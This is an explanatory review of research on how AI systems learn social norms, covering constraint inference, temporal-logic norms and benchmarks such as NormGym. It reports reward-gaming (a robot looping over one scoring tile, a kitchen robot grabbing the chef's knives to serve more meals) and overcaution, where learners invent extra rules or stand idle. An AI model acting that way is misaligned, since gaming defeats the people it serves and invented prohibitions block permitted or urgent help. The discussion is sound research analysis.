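The rooms were small enough for the robot to consider every possible state, and the robot knew from the start how the rooms worked, including that broken vases do not mend. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of this built-in knowledge with neural networks that learned which features mattered and how to simulate backwards. The system could reproduce a simulated robot's skill, such as a way of moving, from a single snapshot of the robot performing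 it.

A harder problem is that the world contains many things nobody wants. The host of the podcast TalkRL raised this with Shah, giving hunger, traffic accidents and dirty dishes as examples. Shah replied that a robot that saw the whole world would also notice the trucks and cargo ships that carry food, and infer that people care about eating. It might conclude that Western countries care about feeding their own citizens and only a little about feeding anyone else. Shah admitted that people might not want the robot to learn this, but thought it was accurate, judging by what countries do instead of what they say.

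Observing what people do works better for inferring preferences than for inferring norms. Flatmates may all agree that everyone should wash up, yet constantly break the rule and resent each other for it. A robot would have to hear them argue about it to learn the norm, because if it saw only the sink, it would conclude that nobody minds dirty dishes.

The method also misses things that people need but have never had to arrange. Shah and colleagues gave the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. It is there in spite of human action, so the robot would not infer that anyone wants it. They thought this mattered little for household robots but might matter for more capable systems. The gap is serious if norms are meant to prevent catastrophes, because the worst catastrophes could involve conditions that nobody has ever been able to disturb.

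### The rule behind a detour

If the robot can watch people move and knows roughly where they are going, it can look for the rule that best explains their detours. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) gave their algorithm a model of the environment, a simple reward such as reaching a goal quickly, and records of what people did, and had it look for the constraints.

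They assumed that people choose a route with a probability proportional to e^R, where R is the route's reward. Good routes are then likely, but people sometimes take worse ones. Suppose there are three ways to the station, and R is minus the number of minutes each takes:

| Route | Minutes | Chance with no rule | Chance if the lawn is forbidden | Chance if the car park is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
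| Across the lawn | 2 | 72% | 0% | 73% |
| Along the road | 3 | 27% | 95% | 27% |
| Through the car park | 6 | 1% | 5% | 0% |

Four people all take the road. With no rule, this would happen about 0.5% of the time, and a ban on the car park would hardly change that. With a ban on the lawn, it would happen about 82% of the time, so the algorithm picks the ban on the lawn.

In general, let Ξ(C) be all the routes that a constraint C would forbid. The best constraint is the one that maximises

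P(Ξ(C)), provided that nobody in the records took a route in Ξ(C),

where P is the probability that people would have taken one of those routes if no constraint existed. In other words, the algorithm looks for the most tempting thing that nobody did.

Without a limit on the number of constraints, this method would forbid too much, because forbidding everything that nobody did always gives the best fit. For example, forbidding the car park as well as the lawn would raise the probability of the four walks from 82% to 100%. Scobee and Sastry therefore added one constraint at a time and stopped when the next one would improve the fit by less than a chosen amount. They proved that at each stage, the constraints found this way rule out at least about 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes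 the same compromise as a weight that balances the fit against the number of constraints.

In a simulated grid of 81 squares, the algorithm found most of the true constraints from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because the goal was to the right, so that move would have been rare even without the ban. Scobee and Sastry also tried the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. After learning from other walks how people crossed the empty room, the algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three squares where there was none.

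The algorithm can infer a rule only if nobody in the records breaks it. If one person had crossed the lawn, it could not have inferred the ban, whereas rule-breaking only lowered the confidence of the robot at the station. Scobee and Sastry identified this as something to fix, and a fix is essential for social norms because people break most of them at least occasionally.

Considering constraints one by one is also impractical outside small grids. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network, ζ, to do the job. It takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). Training alternates between two stages:

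1. A simulated robot learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping to what ζ currently permits.
2. The algorithm compares the robot's behaviour with an expert's and adjusts ζ to permit more of what the expert did and less of what the robot did.

If the robot finds a short cut that the expert never used, ζ falls there, and the robot has to look for something else. The second stage moves ζ in the direction

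(average of ∇log ζ over the expert's behaviour) − (average of ∇log ζ over the robot's behaviour),

where ∇log ζ is the change to the network that most raises log ζ. The two averages cancel once the robot behaves like the expert. A further term keeps ζ close to 1 wherever it can, so that the network doesn't forbid more than it must.

This loop resembles Arbital's story of programmers who patch one harmful plan after another, but it runs in a simulator, where mistakes hurt no one, and the expert's behaviour shows when to stop. After deployment, a new disinfectant or drug could still create an option that neither the expert nor the simulator had included.

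In one test, a robot earned points for driving onto certain tiles of a track. Without constraints, it moved back and forth over a single tile, much like OpenAI's boat. After learning constraints from an expert that drove around the track as intended, the robot drove around it too. Anwar and colleagues also taught two simulated walking robots not to go too far backwards, even though the robots found going backwards easier than going forwards.

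Another imitation method did just as well on these tasks, but it did worse when Anwar and colleagues transferred the learned constraints to two different robots. One had a different body and task, and the other was a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. With the constraints from Anwar and colleagues' method, both robots performed about as well as an expert. With the other method's constraints, they broke no rules but earned less reward than robots that ignored the rules, because those constraints forbade too much. The successful transfer is encouraging for learning norms, because a group's norms should also apply to a newcomer with a different body and task. Anwar and colleagues mention speed limits, which are the same for every vehicle.

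But a constraint is not always a norm. Anwar and colleagues illustrate their method with an expert who takes the longer of two bridges because there is a lion on the shorter one. A robot trained in a simulator without lions can learn from the detour to avoid the short bridge, but not the reason for avoiding it. The reason matters if the robot can fly, because a lion would then be no reason to take the detour, but the robot should still stay away if the bridge is private. The expert would take the same route in either case, so the route alone doesn't show whether the constraint is a norm.

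These algorithms find what people avoid, whether or not a norm forbids it. The volunteers who walked around an obstacle, for example, were not obeying a norm. To learn whether anyone would mind if it did something people avoid, a machine needs other evidence, such as a complaint.

### Rules that depend on the past

Some norms depend on what happened earlier. Whoever borrows a drill should return it, and a guest who has been asked to leave should not come back in. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz argued that IRL in its usual form cannot learn such norms, because the reward functions it looks for don't depend on past events. Their example in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (2018) is a robot that looks after a patient. The patient sometimes asks for care or asks the robot to stop. When she says nothing, the robot should follow her last request.

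They wrote the norm in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time:

G[(asked → (X care) U stopped) ∧ (stopped → (¬X care) U asked)].

G means "always", X means "at the next step", U means "until", and ¬ means "not". Whenever the patient asks for care, the robot must give it from the next step until she tells it to stop. After that, it must not give care until she asks again.

An ordinary reward function scores each step without regard to earlier ones, so the best action depends only on the current state. But when the patient is silent, the robot may need to do opposite things depending on whether she last said yes or no. If the state doesn't record her last request, the two cases can look identical to the robot, and no reward function of this kind will make it behave correctly in both. Kasenberg and colleagues ran a standard IRL method 500 times on demonstrations of correct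 care. In every run, the resulting robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of the steps.

Kasenberg and colleagues argued against the obvious fix of adding the patient's current wish to the state. Designers would have to know in advance which facts about the past will matter, and anyone who knew that would practically know the norm already. Recording the entire past would make every situation unique, so the machine could never apply what it learned in one situation to another. The machine could also learn what to remember, but they pointed out that their own method does this.

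The general argument is sound, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it seems to. The simulated state also recorded whether the robot had given care at the previous step. A robot could therefore comply by obeying any new request and otherwise repeating its last action, and a reward of 1 for each step on which it did so would teach it to do this. IRL failed because this version used one feature for each state, so the reward depended only on the state, not on the robot's action. The patient's requests came at random, so the robot's choice affected only whether the next state recorded care. A reward of this kind makes giving care worthwhile either always or never, and a robot that follows it will be wrong about half the time.

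The worry about recording the entire past is also outdated, because a language model can take in a whole conversation at once and still apply what it learned from other conversations. However, people can't easily tell which rule the model is following, whereas they can inspect and correct a rule written in temporal logic.

Kasenberg and colleagues' method finds such rules by searching through formulas. It scores each formula by the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete from the record for the rest to satisfy it. It then looks for short formulas whose scores differ greatly from those for random behaviour. This comparison keeps the method from favouring rules that random behaviour would satisfy anyway. Kasenberg and colleagues said that the search could find the patient's rule in principle but would take a long time, so they did not show it succeeding where IRL had failed.

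Random behaviour is also a poor baseline. Someone wandering at random would often step on the station lawn but seldom reach the platform, so "always get to the platform" would score well as a norm, alongside "never step on the grass". Kasenberg and colleagues tested the method on demonstrators that followed no norms and only pursued randomly chosen rewards on a small grid. The method still found rules, and a robot that followed them often earned nearly as much as the demonstrators. The researchers considered this promising, because treating others as rule-followers can help to predict them. But a robot that is supposed to share people's norms and not their personal goals would need to know which of the rules are norms.

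### A newcomer in the orchard

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems*, combined several of these ideas and applied them to a group. A norm in their model is a function ν that takes everything an agent has done so far and returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so it can depend on the past. There are two types:

- A *prohibition* forbids an action that has a certain effect. For example, agents must not move onto a square with apples on it in someone else's territory.
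- An *obligation* starts under a certain condition and must be met within a time limit. For example, if more than 30% of the river is dirty, a cleaner must clean it within the next 20 steps.

Each agent wants apples, but loses a certain amount, C(ν), for breaking a norm. If it is unsure whether the norm exists, it multiplies the loss by its confidence. Its reward for a step is therefore

R − Σ P(ν) C(ν) ν(*h*),

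where R is its own reward, *h* is its history, and the sum covers all the norms it has considered.

A newcomer watches the other agents and assumes that they all know and share the same norms. This assumption is often false, but it saves the newcomer from working out what each agent believes. For every candidate norm, the newcomer calculates how good each action would be for the agent it is watching if the norm existed, and converts these values into probabilities with the same kind of exponential formula that Scobee and Sastry used.

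Suppose an agent can take a neighbour's apples, worth 3 to it, or pick some in the open, worth 1. Without a norm against taking the neighbour's apples, it would take them with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 88%. If the norm exists and breaking it carries a penalty of 5, the neighbour's apples are worth −2 and the probability falls to about 5%. Each time the newcomer sees an agent pass up the neighbour's apples, the odds in favour of the norm rise by a factor of about 8. A newcomer that started at 5% would be 96% confident after three such observations. This newcomer can calculate the 88% from what the others want, whereas the robot at the station had to guess that 80% of people would cross the lawn.

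In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms, and weighed 68 candidate norms. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn norms by trial and error had needed millions. The exception was a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that there was no such duty, ending up only 40% confident in it on average.

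The newcomer also came to believe in many norms that did not exist. At the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. When the others followed just one norm, the figures were 57% and 6%. Oldenburg and Tan traced this partly to coincidences. For example, newcomers came to believe that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is dirty, but the river never got that dirty because the others kept cleaning it. Many candidate norms also overlapped, such as rules about a river that is 30% dirty and one that is 40% dirty. The newcomer updated its belief in each one separately, so the same behaviour could count in favour of both, even when one explained it completely.

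For safety, believing in too many norms is usually better than believing in too few. A robot that won't move near a dirty river is useless for a while but hurts nobody. In a group of learners, though, imaginary norms can become real. When Oldenburg and Tan put three newcomers together without any experienced agents, the newcomers tried out possible norms, observed each other complying, and ended up with a shared set. Many of these norms were silly rules in the sense of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They emerged without punishment, since the simulation had no sanctions.

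In another experiment, agents died and newcomers replaced them. Prohibitions on overpicking survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot its obligations even when agents lived for 600. A prohibition applied to all six agents, so a newcomer could learn it from any of the other five. A newcomer had only one other agent to watch for an obligation that belonged to one role. Every ten steps, agents also reconsidered which norms to follow, and they sometimes abandoned an obligation halfway through. These results support Shah's view that learning what not to do is a manageable part of the problem, at least when the machine already knows what the others want and which norms are possible.

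### Where the starting guess comes from

The newcomer in the orchard started with low confidence in all 68 candidates. A person would have thought a rule against taking other people's apples much more likely than one against moving near a dirty river, and would have needed far less evidence to accept it. People bring such expectations from other places, and partly from stories.

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic. Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly, so every description of what they do is labelled as good or bad behaviour. Researchers had already trained a language model on these descriptions to classify behaviour as acceptable or not. Its accuracy was up to 90% on the comic and about 84% on two other collections of text.

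Al Nahian and colleagues then used the classifier to guide agents in three text-based games. In their most elaborate method, a network trained to play the game gives each available action a score. The classifier takes a description of the action and produces one number for how acceptable it seems and another for how unacceptable. The method multiplies the action's score by the difference between these two numbers, and the agent uses the results to choose an action. They also tried simpler methods that multiplied the agent's reward instead.

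In one game, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery and can get information by beating up an informant or by doing him a favour, which takes longer. An agent trained only to maximise its score learned to prefer the violent route, while the agents with the simpler methods almost always took the peaceful one. In another game, set in a post office, the clerk got points for stamping forms and had to give up some of them to help customers. Only the agent with the more elaborate method regularly helped, and it earned about 40% of the best score.

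The classifier was only roughly accurate. Averaged across different people's descriptions of the same actions, its ratings made annoying one's teammates more acceptable than unacceptable, and walking south more unacceptable than acceptable. With one set of descriptions, an agent that otherwise strongly preferred the peaceful route in the superhero game chose a mixture of good and bad actions. The comic also reflects what one Western society expected of children when it was published, so the classifier might be badly wrong about adults in other societies.

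These faults matter less if the classifier supplies only the starting probability. In the station example, a robot that began with 1% confidence in the norm instead of 10% would still have reached about 81% after seeing four people avoid the grass. Oldenburg and Tan suggested using large language models to supply starting probabilities, since they are trained on far more text than one comic. A model could propose likely norms in plain language, and the machine could then adjust its confidence in each by watching people. Starting probabilities would matter most for norms that nobody is ever tempted to break, because watching people provides almost no evidence about them.

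### Joining an unfamiliar team

Most of these machines learn norms by watching people. Shah also suggested building on *ad hoc teamwork*, the problem of getting an agent to work with teammates it has never met or planned with. Researchers had mostly studied it in tasks such as football, where a new player has to find out who attacks, who defends and who expects a pass. Shah thought that in more realistic settings the player would also have to infer the group's norms. He proposed that the problem of AI safety could also be stated as how to put an AI agent into a "team" of humans and have it coordinate well with them.

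A robot that joins a restaurant kitchen for one evening has to work out who cooks and who washes up in order to be useful. It may also notice that people call out when they pass behind each other, and that nobody touches the head chef's knives. It could learn all this just by watching, but its own actions also produce evidence. If it blocks the way to the oven, somebody will complain. But the cooks may behave differently because the robot is there. If they politely walk around it all evening, it could wrongly conclude that nobody minds where it stands.

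A teammate also has to start work before it has finished learning. On TalkRL, Shah described a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice without knowing which filling she wants. Alice can't be reached, but the robot can make the crust, which is the same for every filling, and ask her when she gets home. A machine that had to settle what Alice wanted before it acted could not make this plan. The kitchen robot could do the same with norms. If it isn't sure whether the chef's knives are off limits, it can start with the jobs that don't need them and ask when the chef has a moment. Shah added that a machine that learns and plans at the same time can ask only questions that are likely to matter. For example, the kitchen robot would not need to ask about the rules for banquets if none were booked.

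This approach does not specify what "coordinate well" means. In football, it can be judged by the score. If the restaurant judged its robot by the number of meals served, the robot would have a reason to use the chef's knives whenever they were free and sharper than the others. Meals would come out faster, so by that measure it would be a better teammate than a robot that left the knives alone.

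## How well do AI systems learn norms they have never met?

A kitchen robot that runs on a language model would have read about many norms, but not that nobody in its kitchen uses the back door before noon. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argued that most tests of AI systems cover norms the systems may already have seen in training, and so reveal little about whether they can learn new ones.

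### Norms that models already know

Some tests just ask about norms. Social Chemistry contains human-written rules of thumb for everyday situations, and NormBank sorts norms by social and cultural setting. Recent models are very good at questions like these. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate 37 kinds of behaviour were in 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. Later that year GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 96% of the participants. The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while the participants gave their own opinions.

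Models did worse when they had to interpret a scene. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) showed them first-person videos and asked what the person filming should do next and why. The best model got both answers right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for people, but the models tested are now old.

Acting on a norm that nobody has mentioned is harder still. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on pictures of 550 simulated scenes, each with an ordinary goal such as crossing a road or fetching an object. The models had to plan a series of actions and could reach the goal with or without breaking a familiar norm. They reached the goal 67.4% of the time but followed the norm only 24.7% of the time. In the scenes about washing up, they never washed the dish they had used. A reminder of the general type of norm, such as "traffic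 rules", raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%.

The models had mostly learned these norms but failed to detect that one applied. When Zhao and colleagues described the relevant objects and people to Gemini 3 Pro without mentioning any norm, its compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1%. Giving it five rules retrieved from NormBank raised compliance only to 24.5%, although nobody checked whether those rules were relevant. The descriptions were also a strong hint, since a person had already picked out what mattered.

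### A hidden norm in a café

Li and colleagues wanted norms that no model could have met before, so they invented 50 arbitrary ones. A model controls a newcomer in a small grid world laid out as a café, with a counter, chairs and three doors. The newcomer has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Between five and nine other agents have goals of their own, and the same hidden norm applies to everyone. Whenever an agent breaks it, a red cross appears on that agent for one step. The norms come in four families:

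- *Access* norms limit where agents may go. For example, nobody may leave through the left door.
- *Procedure* norms limit how or when an agent may move. For example, nobody may move on every third turn.
- *Coordination* norms set the shape of the queue at the counter, which may have to bend or zigzag.
- *Allocation* norms divide up shared things. For example, agents in orange shirts may sit only in the top left of the room.

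The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step, the model receives a picture of the café and a text that lists everyone's position. It chooses a move, then writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. The newcomer earns 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for each violation, so a single violation cancels the reward for the whole task. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe some violations.

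In the test, the model can no longer revise its last guess. It plays three new rounds in the café and three in a layout it has not seen, such as a library or a bank. Li and colleagues arranged each round so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes both goals without violating the norm, so standing still does not count as success. The table gives success rates in per cent. All columns except the last are for the café.

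| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |

The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow these norms once it knew them. In the café, it failed about five-sixths less often when it knew the norm. What the models did learn mostly carried over to new layouts, so they had not just memorised safe paths through the café. Four small open-weight models almost never succeeded.

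The human score of 88% counts only the best performance on each norm, because Li and colleagues wanted to check that people could solve the tasks at all. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random sample of 25, so about four people tried each norm. If each person simply succeeded or failed, and everyone had a 41% chance on every norm, the best of four would succeed with probability 1 − 0.59⁴, or about 88%. The average person may therefore have done much better than Claude Opus 5, or somewhat worse.

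Li and colleagues also trained neural networks from scratch by trial and error, with a million steps for each norm. Without penalties, the networks learned to complete nearly every task in the café. With penalties for violations and collisions, they spent more than half their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the test rounds they only waited. They succeeded at most 12.7% of the time. Achiam and colleagues' four-legged robot had failed in a similar way under a large fixed penalty.

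### Learning mostly from one's own mistakes

To see how the models learned, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade every written guess against the true norm on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of these grades. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties.

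The newcomer's guesses improved most after its own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed at step 40 that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. The model kept its guess until it received a penalty itself. Most people who played the same game reported learning either from others or equally from others and their own violations.

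Even a perfect learner would show some of this pattern. A newcomer that acts on its best guess usually receives a penalty only when the guess is wrong, so its own violations come when it has something to learn. Another agent's violation may only confirm what the newcomer already thinks. Compliance can also be weak evidence, as with the lawn behind the car park, which hardly anyone had a reason to cross.

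The set-up adds to the effect because the model's input text lists its own recent penalties, plus up to five older ones, while other agents' penalties appear only as crosses in the current picture. The crosses disappear after one step, so the model has no record of them unless it mentioned them in its own notes. A model with a written log of everyone's penalties might learn more from others. But the lack of a log does not explain the 173 moves, because the model could see at each step that no cross had appeared.

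A machine that learns mainly from its own violations has to break a norm to learn it. That is tolerable if the norm is about how to queue, but it would be a serious weakness in a system meant to avoid catastrophe by following norms, because the first violation might be the catastrophe. People can also learn from other people's violations, for example by seeing someone get shouted at for touching the head chef's knives.

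Some evidence suggests that strong models do learn from others in a more natural setting. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) put six models, one at a time, into simulated group chats without telling them there was a norm to find. In one chat, the members respond to bad exam results with dark jokes, and sympathy is out of place. When the group showed disapproval, Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, backed down or changed its tone within three turns 84.3% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 79.7% of the time, and the other four models between 58% and 72%. The models responded to direct criticism more often than to mockery.

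The more examples of the norm Claude and Gemini had seen before they first broke it, the less they broke it afterwards. The correlations were −0.33 for Claude, −0.24 for Gemini, and close to zero for the other four models. This difference makes it more likely that Claude and Gemini were learning from the other members. Even without learning, a model whose usual style happens to suit the group will break the norm less often and start later, after seeing more examples, but that should have affected the other four models too.

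These norms were plausible and may have appeared in the models' training data, so Jacniacki and Bilski tested a slightly different ability from Li and colleagues. The models' existing tendency to use informal address also affected the results. All six models broke norms that required formal address 27 to 44 percentage points more often than norms that required informal address.

### Practice helps only a little

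Li and colleagues tried to teach the missing skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which came from the same four families. Some versions practised picking the right norm from a list, choosing a permitted move, or judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. One version practised both choosing and judging.

The model got better at these exercises. For instance, its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4%, barely better than guessing, to 79.9%. But when it had to discover a new norm for itself, the version that practised both choosing and judging succeeded in only 13.7% of test rounds (7 of 51), up from 0%. The other versions succeeded at most twice. After training, the model still hardly changed its guesses when it watched other agents. A model this small may not have been able to use what it had practised,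 so the result is weak evidence of how much training would help a larger one.

### Shut out of the debate

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, used a sanction that gives a newcomer much less information than a red cross. Two agents running on GPT-5 Nano discuss 50 difficult exam questions, one after another, and share their reasoning while following one of 48 invented norms, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, using the word "true" exactly twice, or writing "drendal" instead of "and". A newcomer running on a weaker model, Gemma 3 4B, can join in. If its message breaks the norm, the others answer only "No response." If it complies, they share their reasoning with it, which helps it answer correctly. The newcomer mostly watches at first, but by the last question it always takes part.

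Memory alone did not help the newcomer much. Wynn and colleagues gave it a record of its last ten discussions, including the other agents' messages when it had access to them. It still rarely followed the norm and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Running the newcomer on a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, did not solve the problem either.

Wynn and colleagues concluded that language models need a separate component for working out norms. But the newcomer's instructions never mentioned a norm and only encouraged it to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if others were unwilling to engage. It had to infer that a norm might exist before it could look for one, whereas NormGym's instructions state that one may apply. In NormAct, just a reminder of the type of norm greatly increased compliance, and a similar reminder might have helped the newcomer.

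The added component, which Wynn and colleagues call a *normative module*, rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- *Direct Edit* rewrites the message to match the style of earlier discussions.
- *Infer + Edit* first describes the norm in words and then applies the description.
- *Theory of Mind* also estimates what each of the other agents takes the norm to be.
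- *Contrastive* compares messages that follow the norm with messages that got the newcomer shut out.

The modules helped considerably, but the results depended on the model running them and the type of norm. Direct Edit had the best average, following the norm about 61% of the time. Infer + Edit reached 63% on Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three models, but only 6% on Qwen3 8B. The modules succeeded about 61% of the time when they only had to insert a symbol or a fixed phrase, but only about 17% of the time when a word had to appear an exact number of times. Some of these failures may have little to do with learning norms, because a model can learn that "true" must appear twice and still miscount.

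The Contrastive module's rewriting instructions also put it at a disadvantage, because they banned special characters even though a third of the norms required a symbol or an emoji. Its scores on those norms are therefore a poor guide to how well comparing good and bad messages works.

### Norm or habit?

A newcomer also has to distinguish what the group enforces from what its members happen to do. Wynn and colleagues tested this by giving individual agents habits that nobody enforced, such as adding a star or using the made-up word "velmish". The modules that were best at following the norm also copied the most habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the module's description of the norm also required a star, "velmish" and the word "side".

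Direct Edit's copying is unsurprising, since its instructions were to match the style of the discussions. Copying can also be sensible. If a newcomer can't tell whether the star or the lightning bolt gets it into the debate, including both has little downside. But the modules designed to look for the norm had enough information to do better, because a habit that only one member has cannot be a norm that every member follows. The Theory of Mind and Contrastive modules, which use the group's reactions, copied somewhat less.

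Wynn and colleagues then gave copying a downside by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. They told both the newcomer and the module about the limit. Children copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside. The modules mostly kept copying the habits, and the newcomer ran out of room for the norm and the answer. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. This is better evidence of a real failure than the stars were, because copying was no longer a precaution with little downside.

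NormGym seems to suggest the opposite. Li and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms on which it had succeeded every time, but gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody punished, such as waiting after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. But on one of the other two, it took the agents' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the real norm, which was about a door.

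The difference probably has several causes. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models that Wynn and colleagues used in their modules. A red cross shows who broke the norm and when, while "No response." could be a reaction to anything in a message. Waiting after every move would have slowed GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had a reason not to copy the habit. Li and colleagues also used only norms that the model had already mastered, and did not repeat the test with Claude or Gemini. But their test was harder in one respect, because every agent shared the habit and the newcomer could not dismiss it as one member's quirk.

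Even the best models add extra rules to the norms they learn. Li and colleagues split the final guesses into separate rules and found that the true norm did not imply 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules. In one case, Claude described the shape of the queue correctly but added an exit route and several areas to keep out of. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer in the orchard also added extra rules. An invented prohibition could do damage if it stopped a machine from helping in an emergency.

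The strongest evidence against current systems comes from small models, while the frontier models in NormGym could often learn an arbitrary norm from scratch. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wynn and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. In NormGym, success ranged from near zero for the small models to 55.3% for Claude Opus 5, so the newest models may well do better. A higher score would be more reassuring if the model earned it by watching others, because it could also raise its score by learning faster from its own violations.

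## What happens when norms run out or change?

A machine could learn every norm in a café and still not know what to do if the kitchen caught fire. The norms might also not cover a device that nobody there had seen before, or things the machine could do that no customer could. Critics of Shah's proposal raised all three problems, which need different remedies.

### Misapplied norms, missing norms and norms made for humans

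One of Shah's readers imagined a robot that lets someone burn to death because it may not enter a home uninvited. The robot misapplies a norm that works well for ordinary visits. Shah recommended inferring norms from behaviour as well as from written rules, but that might not help here, because a robot that has seen many visitors wait at the door has probably never seen what visitors do when the home is on fire.

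A delivery robot in Pittsburgh made a milder mistake of this kind in 2019. *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2023) reports that it paused for a traffic light on the ramp between the pavement and the road, and blocked a wheelchair user who was trying to cross. It was right to wait for the light, but a person waiting there would have moved aside.

Sometimes no norm covers a situation. The household with the bleach robot had no rule about a new disinfectant when the shop started selling it. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, Hadfield connects new technologies with "things we didn't have to classify before" and explains that courts and other institutions can settle whether they are acceptable. Until someone does, even a machine that knows every existing norm has none to follow in these cases.

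Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give the example of surveillance. It used to take so much labour that governments watched only a few important targets, and a law against watching everybody would have been redundant. Following one person around the clock takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week, or about 4.2 full-time workers, so following everyone in a town of 100,000 would take roughly 420,000. AI can do much of this work cheaply, so people now need a rule they could previously do without.

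Other norms exist but suit only humans, which was the worry behind the irresistibly interesting AI that one of Shah's commenters imagined. A reader of a talk Zhi-Xuan published in 2022 argued more generally that people's rules rely on human habits, morals and limitations, and on other people sharing them. The reader thought the same rules would probably fail in a society of octopuses, however carefully the octopuses had studied people. The reader's example was lobbying, where the norms may depend on people being about as good at resisting persuasion as others are at persuading them.

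Zhi-Xuan thought the reader's concerns had some merit, but perhaps only once AI runs most of the economy. Until then, AI systems will mostly help people with existing jobs, where existing norms or extensions of them will be enough, and people can adjust the norms gradually. Zhi-Xuan admitted that such a gradual transition was a big "if". In a faster one, the reader's concerns would be very relevant, although aligning machines with preferences would be even harder.

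Shah's condition that norms keep up with the world is hard to meet. Suppose one important new technology arrives each month and a community takes a year to agree on a norm for it. At any time, about 12 technologies will have no norm. If AI speeds up invention to one a week and agreement still takes a year, the number rises to 52.

### Following the purpose of a norm

People often handle exceptions by considering what a norm is for. Red lights prevent collisions, so drivers don't have to wait forever at one that is stuck. Arnold and Scheutz call this the *spirit* of a norm, meaning the unstated assumptions that determine when it applies, how far it goes and which other norms outrank it. Someone who keeps queueing in a supermarket while the fire alarm rings has missed the spirit of the norm, as has someone who stands between the line and the track on a station platform and counts that as staying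 behind the line.

Arnold and Scheutz doubt that a machine could learn this from behaviour alone. Suppose a distracted pedestrian steps in front of a truck. A robot ought to push them out of the way, but it has rarely seen anyone push another person, and never for this reason. A reward function inferred from ordinary street scenes would give it no incentive to push. People could rate examples of good and bad behaviour, but Arnold and Scheutz ask how many ratings it would take to teach a robot to follow a request such as "show her some respect".

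One proposal is to combine learning from data with explicit reasoning. The machine would represent each norm in a form that people could question and correct. If an unusual spill made a supermarket aisle dangerous, the manager could tell the cleaning robot, and it would clean elsewhere without first trying to mop the spill. The machine would also recognise norms in new places by their resemblance to several familiar cases. For example, no single feature marks where customers pay in every shop, but the machine could recognise a checkout that a clerk has set up on the pavement because it has something in common with most other checkouts.

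Arnold and Scheutz described a research problem but did not build such a machine. Their doubts about learning from data now look too strong, since any recent language model can explain why nobody should queue during a fire. It is less certain that an agent built on such a model would apply this knowledge while shopping, because the models in NormAct often knew a norm but failed to recognize that it was relevant.

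Knowing a norm's purpose can also help where no norm exists. The household's limit on bleach prevents fumes, so a robot that knew this could apply the same limit to the new disinfectant. Silly rules are harder to extend because they have no such purpose. If the Awá began making arrows from a new material, a robot that understood archery perfectly could not tell from that alone whether the arrows had to be smoked.

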